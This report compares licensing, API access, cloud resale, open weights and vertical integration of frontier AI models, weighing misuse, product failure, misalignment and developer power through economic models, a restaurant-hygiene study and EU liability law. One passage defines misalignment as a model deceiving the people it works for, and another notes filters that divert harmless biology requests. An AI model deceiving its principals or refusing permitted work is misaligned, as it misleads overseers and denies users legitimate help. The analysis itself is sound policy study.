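# Licensing or vertical integration of frontier AI models: which is safer

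## Ways of distributing a frontier model, and what "safer" could mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Alibaba in China, and each must decide how others can use them. A company can sell access to other firms, which build the model into their own products. It can also reserve the model for its own apps, publish it for anyone to download, or use it only internally. These choices affect safety in conflicting ways. A company that keeps tight control of its model can watch for abuse and fix faults itself, but it also gains a great deal of power.

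A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and, with some skill, alter it. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into a product or service. The same company may do both. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the workspace app Notion building a feature on Anthropic's Claude, where Anthropic is the developer and Notion is the deployer. Notion is also an intermediary, a firm between the developer and the end user. Cloud companies that resell models and firms that host them are also intermediaries.

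In this report, licensing means giving other firms a contractual right to resell a model, build on it or run it. In AI policy debates, the word often means a government permit that a company would need before training or releasing a powerful model. That is a separate issue, because a state could require permits from every developer, regardless of how the developer sells its models.

Vertical integration means that one company both develops the model and supplies the products through which people use it. Xu and colleagues give the example of Databricks, a data company that bought the model developer MosaicML in 2023. A developer can also integrate towards its inputs by owning its chips or data centres. Google owns both and still supplies its Gemini models to Apple, its main competitor in phones, so owning the inputs does not determine who gets the model. The full-integration case that Xu and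 colleagues analyse commits the merged firm to its own model. This is a useful simplification for an economist, but a company with its own products can also sell its models to others. Anthropic sells Claude apps and also sells the underlying models to companies whose products compete with those apps.

### Six arrangements

A developer has several options between keeping a model in-house and giving it away. They differ in who runs the weights, who sees the prompts, who deals with the user and who can change the safeguards. Safeguards come in two layers. The inner layer is the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, which is part of the weights themselves. The outer layer consists of filters, account checks and monitoring around the model. A firm that runs the weights on its own systems can switch off the outer layer, and a firm free to retrain them can also remove the inner one.

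In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is open to all users but passes requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on its outputs) to a weaker model. Mythos 5 lifts some of those safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has approved. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, keep the same design.

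| Arrangement | Who runs the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who can change the safeguards | Who deals with the user | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Developer | Developer | Developer | Nobody; the users are the developer's staff | Anthropic's engineers using Fable 5.2 before its release |
| Developer's own products | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Fable 5.2 in the Claude apps |
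| Direct programming interface (API) | Developer | Deployer and developer | Developer; the deployer can add its own | Deployer | Notion's External Agents feature |
| Resale through a cloud company | Cloud company | Customer; the developer too, if its terms require it | Developer; the customer can add its own | Customer, with the cloud company handling the account | Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock |
| Licensed copy on the customer's servers | Customer | Customer, unless it builds the system so that nobody can look | Customer, within the contract | Customer | Apple's models based on Gemini |
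| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Alibaba's Qwen |

"Runs" here means controlling the software, since many developers rent the machines underneath.

Internal use is often only a stage before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company's engineers used the two models before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A developer that only ever used its strongest model internally would be the extreme case of integration. An API lets another company's software send prompts to a model and get replies. When Notion builds a feature on Anthropic's API, Notion deals with the user and decides what the feature does, while Anthropic can filter the prompts and replies. A deployer can also restrict access further by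 giving its customers only a set kind of result, such as a software patch, without letting them prompt the model.

Cloud resale is harder to classify because the contract can change who sees customers' data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* describes the older rule, under which AWS keeps each developer's models in a dedicated account inside its own network, the developer cannot enter that account, and no prompts go to the developer. According to InfoQ (2026), Bedrock passed many customers' legal and procurement reviews because of that guarantee. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and replies be kept for 30 days, wherever a customer bought the model. AWS therefore documents a setting that shares a customer's data with the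 model's developer, and certain models will not work without it.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement by early September, after customers objected. The company announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage controlled by the customer. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page current to November, still sets 30-day retention as the default but lets eligible customers do without it for a limited time in their own internal applications. Anthropic's usage rules and live filters apply either way. The rules on who sees the prompts therefore changed twice in under three months, without any change in the kind of arrangement.

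AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic itself handles the retained data as it does on its own API. Two companies that both get Claude through Amazon could therefore have different parties holding their prompts.

Apple's use of Gemini is the nearest current example of a licensed copy. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published in January, the two companies said that the next generation of Apple's models would be based on Gemini models and Google's cloud technology. In June Apple presented five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Two run on the user's device and two on servers with Apple's own chips. The strongest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that Apple keeps complete control of the software even there, and that its devices trust only server software that Apple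 has cryptographically approved. Apple promises that the servers never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple.

The safety work has moved to Apple as well. Apple does its own alignment training across languages, runs its own guardrail models and hires people to attack the system before release. The user deals with Siri. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*, describes Siri as entirely separate from Google's assistant, although both use Gemini models.

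Apple's deal with Google is an imperfect example of licensing, though. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a Bloomberg report that Apple pays $1 billion a year and a *Financial Times* report that the deal is a cloud-computing contract rather than a licence. The companies gave no financial or technical details when they announced it, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether Google kept any say over Apple's safeguards. It is also debatable who the developer is. Apple writes of scaling up the models' initial training, which suggests that it did more than adjust a finished Gemini model. The case is still useful because Google let another firm build on its technology, and control over prompts, safeguards and users passed to that firm.

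A developer that releases open weights gives up that control altogether. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site where people share models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. The count reflects how often people have altered and reposted the models, not how widely they are used, but it gives a sense of how many people can change the safeguards. Alibaba also charges other customers to run Qwen on its own cloud.

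Companies commonly mix these methods. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed and has published the weights of a separate family, gpt-oss. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, then in 2026 offered Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 in its apps, on its own platform and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Sorting companies into licensors and integrators therefore makes little sense, because they decide how to distribute each model separately and, in the case of Mythos and Fable, each version.

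### Four kinds of harm

Which arrangement is safer depends on the harm in question, and people who argue about it often have different harms in mind.

Fable 5's filters target deliberate misuse by users, such as getting the model's help with a cyberattack or a dangerous virus beyond what an internet search would supply. The user may not be the paying customer. Willing reports that the abuses Anthropic described to explain its retention rule included cases in which someone had stolen or misappropriated a business customer's credentials. The user may also be a government. Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, reports that the US Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let defence agencies use Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. People who think those uses are wrong will see the refusal as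 a safeguard against misuse, while those who think an elected government should decide such things will think it gives a private company too much say.

Product failures happen without anyone intending harm. Early press reports described a Siri that could find a photo, edit it and email it to a contact. A mistake at the last step could send a private picture to the wrong person. The fault might lie in the model, in the deployer's instructions to it, or in how the two interact. Overcautious safeguards can also cause failures. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry, so a biologist doing harmless work would usually have got the weaker model's answers.

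The model itself can also act harmfully, by deceiving the people it works for or pursuing something that neither developer nor user intended. Researchers call this misalignment. Anthropic's automated tests found a low level of it in Mythos 5, similar to that of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the company inferred that Fable 5 would score much the same because the underlying model is the same. The filters that separate Fable from Mythos limit what users can get out of the model, but by Anthropic's reasoning they barely change how it is inclined to act. The evidence is limited because it comes from the developer's own test, and because the score combines what the model would do of its own accord with its cooperation in a user's misuse.

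Finally, the developer may abuse its power. Its leaders, or a few employees, might use the model against rivals, customers or the public, or decide who gets access in ways that serve themselves. Urwin reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, "fear-based marketing" and an excuse to consolidate technology and power. A competitor's accusation is weak evidence of motive, especially since OpenAI released its own GPT-5.4-Cyber to only a few organisations. Whatever its motive, Anthropic, with some prompting from the US government, chose which banks and software companies could use the strongest tool for finding security holes.

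### Why reducing one harm can increase another

These harms trade off against each other because they depend on the same controls. A developer that can read prompts, block accounts and withdraw a model can use those powers to stop a criminal, but also to put pressure on a competitor. A developer that hands the controls to someone else can no longer do either.

Storing prompts makes misuse easier to detect but puts confidential data at risk. Anthropic argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests, because each one looks innocent by itself. Keeping 30 days of traffic helps to find it. But that traffic includes confidential work from banks, hospitals and law firms, which is why many of them balked at the rule and why Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Apple chose the opposite for Siri. If no one stores Siri requests, Apple and Google can't exploit them, but they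 also can't search a month of requests for someone who is assembling an attack piece by piece. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a phone assistant, but not for a model that can break into networks.

Restricting access can also reduce some risks while leaving others in place or making them worse. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April 2026 so that defenders could repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. On launch day, according to a Bloomberg report that Urwin summarises, members of a private Discord group gained access to the model through an outside vendor's systems, using the credentials of a member who worked as an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment. Keeping the model entirely in-house would have blocked that route, but it would also have kept the model from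 Mozilla, which used an early version to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. It would not have addressed misalignment either, since Anthropic's staff would still have been running the model, and fewer outsiders would have been able to notice if it misbehaved.

Open weights reverse the balance by giving customers more independence and the developer less control. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued, in a letter that Xu and colleagues cite, that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Many of the signatories have a commercial stake in that conclusion, but the argument is sound to the extent that a developer cannot cut off or overcharge someone who already has a copy. The developer also cannot stop that person from removing the safeguards. Anthropic says it blocks distillation for the same reason,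 since distillation could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards.

It is less clear whether licensing or integration better prevents product failures. A deployer that knows its customers may catch mistakes the developer would miss, as Apple hopes to do by having native speakers test its models in each supported language. But when two firms divide the work, each may assume the other has checked the model. An integrated company avoids this gap between firms but lacks a second firm's review.

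How much each of these effects matters depends on what the model can do. Apple's smallest model has 3 billion weights and fits on a phone. A thief who copied it would gain little, and its most likely harms are ordinary mistakes. A single outsider who misused Mythos 5 could do serious harm. Comparing a licensed phone assistant with a restricted hacking tool would therefore mostly measure the difference between the models. Comparing Mythos 5 with Fable 5 is fairer, because they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and who is permitted to use them.

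## Who has a reason to pay for safety

Safety work costs money. A developer pays people to attack its model and find weaknesses, collects examples of bad behaviour, retrains the model and runs filters around it. A company that cares only about profit will pay for a safety measure when its own gain exceeds the cost, but much of the gain can go to others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might offer customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that avoids the mistake protects its reputation, and its customers avoid a loss. The developer whose extra training prevented the mistake gains only if it can charge the agencies more.

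Suppose a safety measure costs 10. It saves 18 for the firms that sell products built on the model and 30 for outsiders, meaning people who neither make nor buy the products, such as victims of a fraud the measure would have blocked. A developer that licenses its model might recover half of the product firms' saving through higher fees. It would then gain only 9, so it would not spend 10 on the measure. A vertically integrated firm owns the products, so it would keep the whole 18 and pay for the measure.

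If the measure costs 25 instead, the integrated firm declines too, although the measure would bring society as a whole a gain of 48.

| Cost of the measure | Licensing developer, which gains 9 | Integrated firm, which gains 18 | Worthwhile for society, which gains 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | Pays | Pays | Yes |
| 9 to 18 | Declines | Pays | Yes |
| 18 to 48 | Declines | Declines | Yes |
| Above 48 | Declines | Declines | No |

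Integration therefore makes measures that cost between 9 and 18 worth paying for, because the developer no longer has to share the saving with its customers. The merged firm still has no reason to pay for measures that cost between 18 and 48, because it ignores what outsiders gain. How much integration helps depends on who bears the harm. If a phone assistant sends a photo to the wrong person, the user complains or leaves, so the firm bears most of the damage. But nearly all the damage falls on people who never bought the product when a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, so merging the developer with the deployer barely changes the incentive to prevent it.

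The example also assumes that the integrated firm owns all the products. Suppose six deployers each save 3. A developer that buys one of them and stops selling to the other five gains only 3 from the measure, unless its own product wins their customers. That is less than the 9 it gained as a pure licensor. If it buys one deployer and keeps selling to the others, it gains 3 from its own product and half of the remaining 15 through fees, a total of 10.5, so it pays for the measure. This mixed arrangement is close to Anthropic's. A developer's incentive to pay for safety depends on how much of the model's total use earns it money, so integrating by cutting off customers can weaken that incentive.

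Some safety measures save deployers nothing or even leave them worse off. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule largely protected outsiders, while its customers bore the burden. Anthropic imposed the rule anyway, so short-term profit can't fully explain what developers do, although the company soon made concessions when customers objected.

### Paying first and bargaining later

In the example, the developer recovered half of the deployers' saving. Tsoy offers an explanation of why it would not recover all of it, using an economic model with one developer and several competing deployers. Events happen in four stages:

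1. The developer enters the market and chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer negotiates with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer chooses how much safety work of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

At every stage the companies maximise their profits, taking the earlier decisions as given and anticipating the later ones.

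The AI model lowers a deployer's production costs but also causes accidents, which cost the deployer money through fines or a damaged reputation. Tsoy combines the two in one formula:

c = a + b/n^β

Here c is the deployer's cost of supplying one unit of its product, including the cost of accidents. The term a is the cost that would remain even with perfect safety training of the AI model. The term b is the extra cost that training can remove, so it is large where accidents are expensive. The amount of useful safety data is n, and β (beta) measures how quickly more data reduces the extra cost. If β is 0.5, a deployer needs four times as much data to halve that extra cost. Tsoy bases this relationship on scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI models improve with more training data.

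The developer and the deployer both contribute to n. The deployer's data count in full because they come from its own product. The developer's data are more general, so Tsoy raises their quantity to a power ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the developer's examples do as much for a travel agency as 100 of the agency's own. But the developer's work helps every deployer at once.

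The fee comes from a standard bargaining rule named after the mathematician John Nash. The two sides agree on the fee that maximises

(deployer's gain)^(1 − φ) × (developer's gain)^φ

where φ (phi) is the developer's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. Each side's gain is what it earns with the deal minus what it would earn without it, given the fees that other deployers are paying. If φ is 0.5 and the fee is a flat subscription, the two sides split the gain evenly.

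This rule produces the shortfall. If the deployers as a group stand to gain 100 before the fee, after covering the cost of running the model, the developer gets 50. If the developer has already carried out the safety measure, the deployers' gain before the fee rises to 118 and the developer gets 59, which is 9 more for a measure that cost 10. The 10 does not affect the negotiated fee because the developer has spent it whether or not a deployer signs. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

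The measure creates a net gain of 8, which both sides could share if they agreed on the price beforehand. Tsoy describes the obstacle as a collective-action problem, in which the deployers would together be willing to pay the developer for more safety work, but their separate fee negotiations don't produce that payment. In practice, the deployers would also have to verify that the developer had done the work, which is hard for a customer that sees only the model's replies.

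Tsoy finds that developers invest more when they charge a subscription than when they add a margin to the price of each token, the small unit of text they use to measure usage. The margin discourages deployers from using the model, so the developer captures less of the gain.

In Tsoy's formulas, with a subscription fee and while deployers still add safety data of their own, the developer collects φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times as much safety data as would maximise the industry's combined profit. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the developer keeps half the gain but collects only a quarter of that amount.

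The developer's underspending does not necessarily make the finished products less safe. In Tsoy's analysis, each deployer aims for a certain total amount of safety data and adds whatever the developer has left out. Suppose the target is equivalent to 100 of the deployer's own examples. If the developer's work is worth 25, the deployer adds 75; if it is worth 50, the deployer adds 50. The product is equally safe either way, but money is wasted because every deployer pays separately for work the developer could have done once. Products are less safe only if the right amount of work by the developer would have taken them beyond the deployers' target.

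That reassurance depends on deployers being able to do the safety work that the developer doesn't. A travel agency can collect examples of bad legal advice and filter its chatbot's replies. But an ordinary API customer can't change the weights, and it would struggle to find out whether the underlying model sometimes deceives its users. If the developer doesn't fix faults of that kind, there may be nobody else who can.

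Competition between deployers has the opposite effect. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, so it invests more in safety than is best for the industry's combined profit. With five deployers and a product similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, the formulas imply that a small cost reduction is worth 2.3 times as much to the deployer that achieves it as to the whole industry. This is because more than half of the deployer's gain comes at its rivals' expense. Competition also raises what deployers will pay for a safer model, so the developer may also invest more than is best for the industry if there are many deployers with similar products.

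This complicates the case for integration. Tsoy's model does not include an integrated firm, but the nearest equivalent is the benchmark in which the developer and all the deployers coordinate their investments and fees to maximise their combined profit. Competing for one another's customers would no longer give them a reason to invest in safety. A company that bought every deployer might therefore spend more on making the model safe and less on making each product safe. A company that bought only one would still compete with the others. But more competition doesn't always mean more safety, because each additional deployer reduces the others' sales, which gives them less reason to spend on reducing accidents.

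Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and analyzes lower-impact errors, which occur in proportion to how much people use the model and decline steadily as developers and deployers add safety data. A model that helps someone make a dangerous virus falls outside this analysis, since a single case could be disastrous. Even for ordinary errors, Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts profits and what consumers get from the products, but not the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy adds that harm in an appendix and finds that the best level of safety investment could rise or fall. It can fall because people use safer, cheaper models more, which leads to more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

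Tsoy also assumes that all deployers have the same costs and that AI does not let one of them drive the others out of business. The results therefore apply better to a stable industry buying a useful tool than to an industry that AI is disrupting.

### Minimum safety rules and the risk of backfiring

If the market provides too little safety, a government could set a minimum. Tsoy considers one minimum for finished products and another for the developer's model. A minimum for products changes nothing if it is below the level deployers would choose without it. A minimum above that level makes deployers do more, and the developer does at least as much as before. A minimum for the developer's model raises the developer's investment if it was below the minimum. Deployers may then do less, but the total does not fall.

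Neither rule makes products less safe in this analysis, but a strict one reduces profits, so deployers might stop using the AI model or the developer might leave the market. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that work and fines large enough to deter cheating. Another option is a subsidy to the developer, which could correct the deployers' failure to pay collectively for safety work. The government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

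Making the developer pay for accidents has a less obvious effect. An appendix to Tsoy's paper finds that if the law only shifts part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, the developer raises its fees and investment stays the same, but that adding new liability can raise or lower investment.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a more worrying conclusion about minimum rules. It also studies a developer and a deployer that each invest in safety, but they agree on how to divide the revenue before either invests. Revenue rises in proportion to the finished product's safety. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so every further improvement costs more than the last.

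In their simplest example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 without regulation. A rule that requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49 lowers the product's safety level to 0.49.

For example, if the companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each contributes 0.25 and earns a profit of 0.1875. If the law requires the deployer to deliver 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the deployer to do all the work. The developer's profit rises to 0.245 because it receives half of almost the same revenue and has no costs. The deployer's profit falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. A weaker rule would reduce safety much more, with a minimum of 0.38 lowering it from 0.50 to 0.38.

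Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed division of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind will backfire. The danger is greater when the developer's share is larger. They propose regulating both companies. In the same example, a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Without the rule, each company would like the other to invest more but cannot hold it to a promise. The rule binds both, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

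Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier paper's simpler costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. Two differences seem to explain most of it.

The two analyses differ in how deployers respond when a developer cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's analysis, deployers already aim for a safety target and make up any shortfall, so a minimum rule below that target gives the developer no new opportunity to cut back. In the analysis by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety however much the developer has done, so if the developer cuts back, the product gets worse and both lose revenue. A minimum rule obliges the deployer to make up the difference, which lets the developer stop investing.

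The two versions also differ in when the companies set the price. If they have already agreed on a revenue share, the developer can push safety costs onto the deployer without receiving a smaller share. In Tsoy's version, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested. A deployer facing large extra safety costs gains less from the model and will pay less for it, so the developer bears part of the cost it tried to avoid. Negotiating after the investment therefore discourages the developer from exploiting a weak rule, although it also discourages it from investing enough.

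Real contracts include both kinds of arrangement. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 study of AI partnerships, which Xu and colleagues cite, documented differences in revenue sharing, control and exclusivity. A long-term revenue share resembles the contract that Laufer and colleagues study, while an API price that the developer can revise after each new model is closer to Tsoy's. Setting a low minimum for deployers alone is risky if the regulator doesn't know which kind is more common. A minimum for both companies is safer in this respect because it doesn't necessarily lower safety in either analysis, though carelessly chosen levels could still do harm.

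### Integration and the work of adapting a model

Xu and colleagues examine integration directly, but the effort in their economic model is adapting an AI model to a product, and they leave out safety benefits. Their analysis has two periods. In the first, a single developer sells access to a deployer, which pays a fee per unit of use and invests in adaptation. In the second, a rival developer appears and the deployer may switch. Experience with the first developer's model makes it cheaper to keep adapting that model, and they assume in their main analysis that none of this experience carries over to the rival's.

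If the developer and deployer merge, the fee between them disappears. The merged firm keeps all the revenue from each unit of use, so it has more reason to improve the product. But in the main version of the analysis, it must stay with its own model even when the rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Integration raises the two companies' joint profit, consumers' benefit and overall welfare when experience with one particular model is valuable enough, but it can lower all three when that experience is worth little.

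The settings Xu and colleagues use for several graphs show how large both effects can be. A unit of use brings in 5, and the original developer charges 2.5 for it. By their formulas, merging doubles first-period effort from about 3.1 to 6.25, because the merged firm keeps the full 5. If experience has no value, the merged firm's effort stays at 6.25 in the second period. By then, a separate deployer would have switched to the rival, which charges only 0.5. The deployer could also reuse tools that the first developer had published, and its effort would reach about 14.

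Letting the merged firm use the rival's model for some of its operations is better than locking it into its own model completely. But the firm may still choose its own model for everything when consumers would be better off with the rival's.

Part of the reasoning behind these results may apply to safety, since adapting a model to a product includes testing how it behaves there, but the results are not a forecast about safety. A merged firm would have more reason to pay for that testing because it would keep all the revenue from a better product. It would also be slower to abandon its own model if a rival released a safer one. But the effort that Xu and colleagues study makes a product more attractive to its users, who then use it more. Safety work that protects outsiders does not increase use, so removing the internal fee gives the merged firm no more reason to do it.

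### Evidence from franchised restaurants

Tsoy, Laufer and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all derive their conclusions from assumptions and don't test those conclusions against what AI companies spend. Restaurant chains offer a partial test because many run some restaurants themselves and license their name to independent owners, called franchisees, who run the others. The food, equipment and brand are much the same, but the owners' incentives differ.

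A customer who gets food poisoning at one restaurant may avoid the whole chain. A franchisee that saves money on cleaning keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss, because other restaurants in the chain lose customers too. Economists call this free-riding on a shared reputation. A company that owns all the restaurants bears the entire loss, so it has more reason to keep them clean.

Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, looked for this effect in Los Angeles County, using 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, deducting, for example, 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. Diners rarely saw the results until January 1998, when the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. The change followed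 a television report that used hidden cameras to expose dirty restaurants.

The cards let Jin and Leslie test whether franchisees were less clean because they were free-riding on the chain's reputation. If so, the difference should disappear once each restaurant had its own public grade, since a dirty restaurant could no longer rely on the chain's good name. The difference should remain if it had another cause, such as franchisees' higher cleaning costs.

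| Average hygiene score | Before grade cards | After grade cards |
|---|---|---|
| All restaurants | 76.77 | 89.62 |
| Chain restaurants, company-owned | 82.94 | 92.70 |
| Chain restaurants, franchised | 81.84 | 92.87 |
| Burger King, company-owned | 86.98 | 94.04 |
| Burger King, franchised | 82.09 | 94.14 |
| McDonald's, company-owned | 81.09 | 91.50 |
| McDonald's, franchised | 81.78 | 92.69 |

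The restaurants' scores followed the pattern that free-riding would produce. Before the cards, company-owned restaurants scored 1.1 points higher than franchised ones, and afterwards the gap disappeared. At Burger King it fell from 4.9 points to about zero. In a comparison that adjusted for location, type of food and differences between the largest chains, franchised restaurants scored 0.7 points lower. In another, which followed the same restaurants over time, franchised ones improved by 1.1 points more than company-owned ones after the cards arrived.

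But the effect is small and not entirely consistent. Scores within each group typically varied by about 12 points, so an average difference of one point barely helps predict any particular restaurant's score. McDonald's franchisees were slightly cleaner than its company-owned restaurants even before the cards, and at Taco Bell there was no difference. In one of the comparisons designed to rule out cost differences, the franchisees' disadvantage shrank to 0.2 points and was no longer statistically significant once Jin and Leslie allowed for differences between cities. Twenty restaurants changed from company ownership to franchising before the cards, and their average score rose from 78.9 to 83.2, whereas free-riding should have lowered it. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners make improvements when they take over, which is plausible but would make changes of ownership a poor test of the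 theory.

Belonging to a chain mattered more for hygiene than who owned the restaurant. Before the grade cards, even franchisees scored about five points above the average for all restaurants. Chains with more of their US restaurants in Los Angeles also tended to be cleaner, which Jin and Leslie attribute to closer monitoring by headquarters. A licensor with a reputation to protect can apparently get much of the benefit of ownership by inspecting its licensees.

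Publishing the results seems to have had a larger effect than either. The average score for all restaurants rose by almost 13 points, although part of that rise reflects a change in scoring. Inspectors could deduct up to 25 extra points for their overall impression until the county abolished those deductions in July 1997. The change applied to company-owned and franchised restaurants alike, so it distorts the comparison between them less.

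The analogy with AI holds best when a deployer advertises the developer's name. If a careless company sells a poor product as "powered by" a well-known model, some of the damage falls on the developer and its other customers. But many deployers use their own names. An iPhone owner who gets a bad answer from Siri will blame Apple, and may not know that Google's technology is involved. Apple therefore has little chance to free-ride on Google's reputation, but Google also has less to lose if its technology was at fault.

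The restaurant study also concerns only the licensee's effort. It doesn't address the problem Tsoy describes, which is whether the licensor invests enough. A burger chain's kitchen methods change slowly, and a franchisee can clean its own kitchen, but most AI deployers depend on the developer for a new model every few months and can fix only some of its faults.

Public grades like those for restaurants would be harder to apply to AI models. An inspector can look for cockroaches, but a tester may never try the prompt that makes a model misbehave. Diners can also avoid the risk by reading the card in the window and eating somewhere else, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack has no say in which model the attacker uses.

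## Accountability when something goes wrong

The threat of fines and lawsuits gives a company a reason to pay for safety only if someone can hold it to account. Accountability requires a way to identify the party responsible for the harm, records that show what caused it, and a court, regulator or customer with the power to make that party pay or change what it does. Integration looks better than licensing here, because a company that trained the model, ran it and dealt with the user has no business partner to blame.

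### One wrong answer, delivered three ways

Suppose a woman in the EU asks an AI model whether she can take two medicines together. The answer is yes, and she ends up in hospital. She might have used the developer's own app or a pharmacy chain's app. The pharmacy's app might send her question to the model through the developer's API, or the pharmacy might run a licensed copy of the model on its own servers, after retraining it on its leaflets.

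Her best legal route would probably be the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. This rule now covers software, whether standalone, built into a device or part of a service, according to *Software, digital products and AI*, a guide from the law firm Wolf Theiss. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, an update from another law firm, the directive covers only products that reach the market after 8 December, so older law governs an app released in November.

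If the user was on the developer's own app, the developer is the manufacturer and the obvious defendant. It had the conversation on its own systems and knows which version of the model replied. It can add a filter to block the answer and later retrain the model.

With the API, the pharmacy is the manufacturer of the app and the developer of a component. The directive makes both liable if a defect in the component made the whole app defective, and she can then claim the full amount from either. But neither company alone may know what went wrong. The pharmacy wrote the instructions that its app adds to each question, and the app may also have attached a page from the pharmacy's list of medicines. If that page was out of date, the model may have summarised it correctly and still given a wrong answer. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in how the pharmacy designed the app.

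When the model is licensed, the pharmacy has all the records of use, and the developer has only its records of training and testing the original. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer itself, so retraining the model makes the pharmacy the main target of a claim. The pharmacy would want to show that the original model gave the same bad advice. If it had kept an unmodified copy, it could ask that copy the same question many times, since a model's replies vary.

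| | Developer's own app | Pharmacy's app using the API | Pharmacy's app using a retrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Developer | Pharmacy; developer too if the model was defective | Pharmacy; developer too if the fault was in the original model |
| Who has the records | Developer | Pharmacy for the app; developer for the model, and for prompts if it keeps them | Pharmacy for use and retraining; developer for the original training |
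| Who can fix the fault | Developer | Pharmacy for its instructions and data; developer for the model | Pharmacy, though a deep fault may need a new model from the developer |

Every company in the table could also argue that the answer was not a product. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The woman would reply that her complaint concerns software that generates bad advice, not a text that someone wrote and published. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as information or as part of a software product, and integration doesn't make that question easier.

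Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a company can't disclose a conversation it never stored, and under the preamble, missing logs justify the same presumption only if another law required the product to keep them. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect can still ask a court to presume one, but she must show that a defect was likely.

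Reed Smith notes that companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the directive. A developer therefore can't use its licence terms to avoid an injured user's claim. The firm also notes that a failure to provide security updates can itself be a defect. Because the developer remains responsible for updates within its control, it has a reason to keep supporting old versions or to withdraw them.

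The directive has gaps as well. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) lists psychological harm among the losses people can now recover, but the directive requires a medically recognised condition. It does not compensate a business for lost profits, or anyone for humiliation or loss of privacy alone. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes an altered open-weight model and a company builds it into a paid app, an injured user can sue the company but not the hobbyist.

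### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties before any harm occurs. Under the Act, a company that puts a model or a finished system on the market is a "provider", and whoever uses a system in their work is a "deployer". A pharmacy that offers an app under its own name would therefore be the app's provider under the Act, although it is a deployer in this report's sense.

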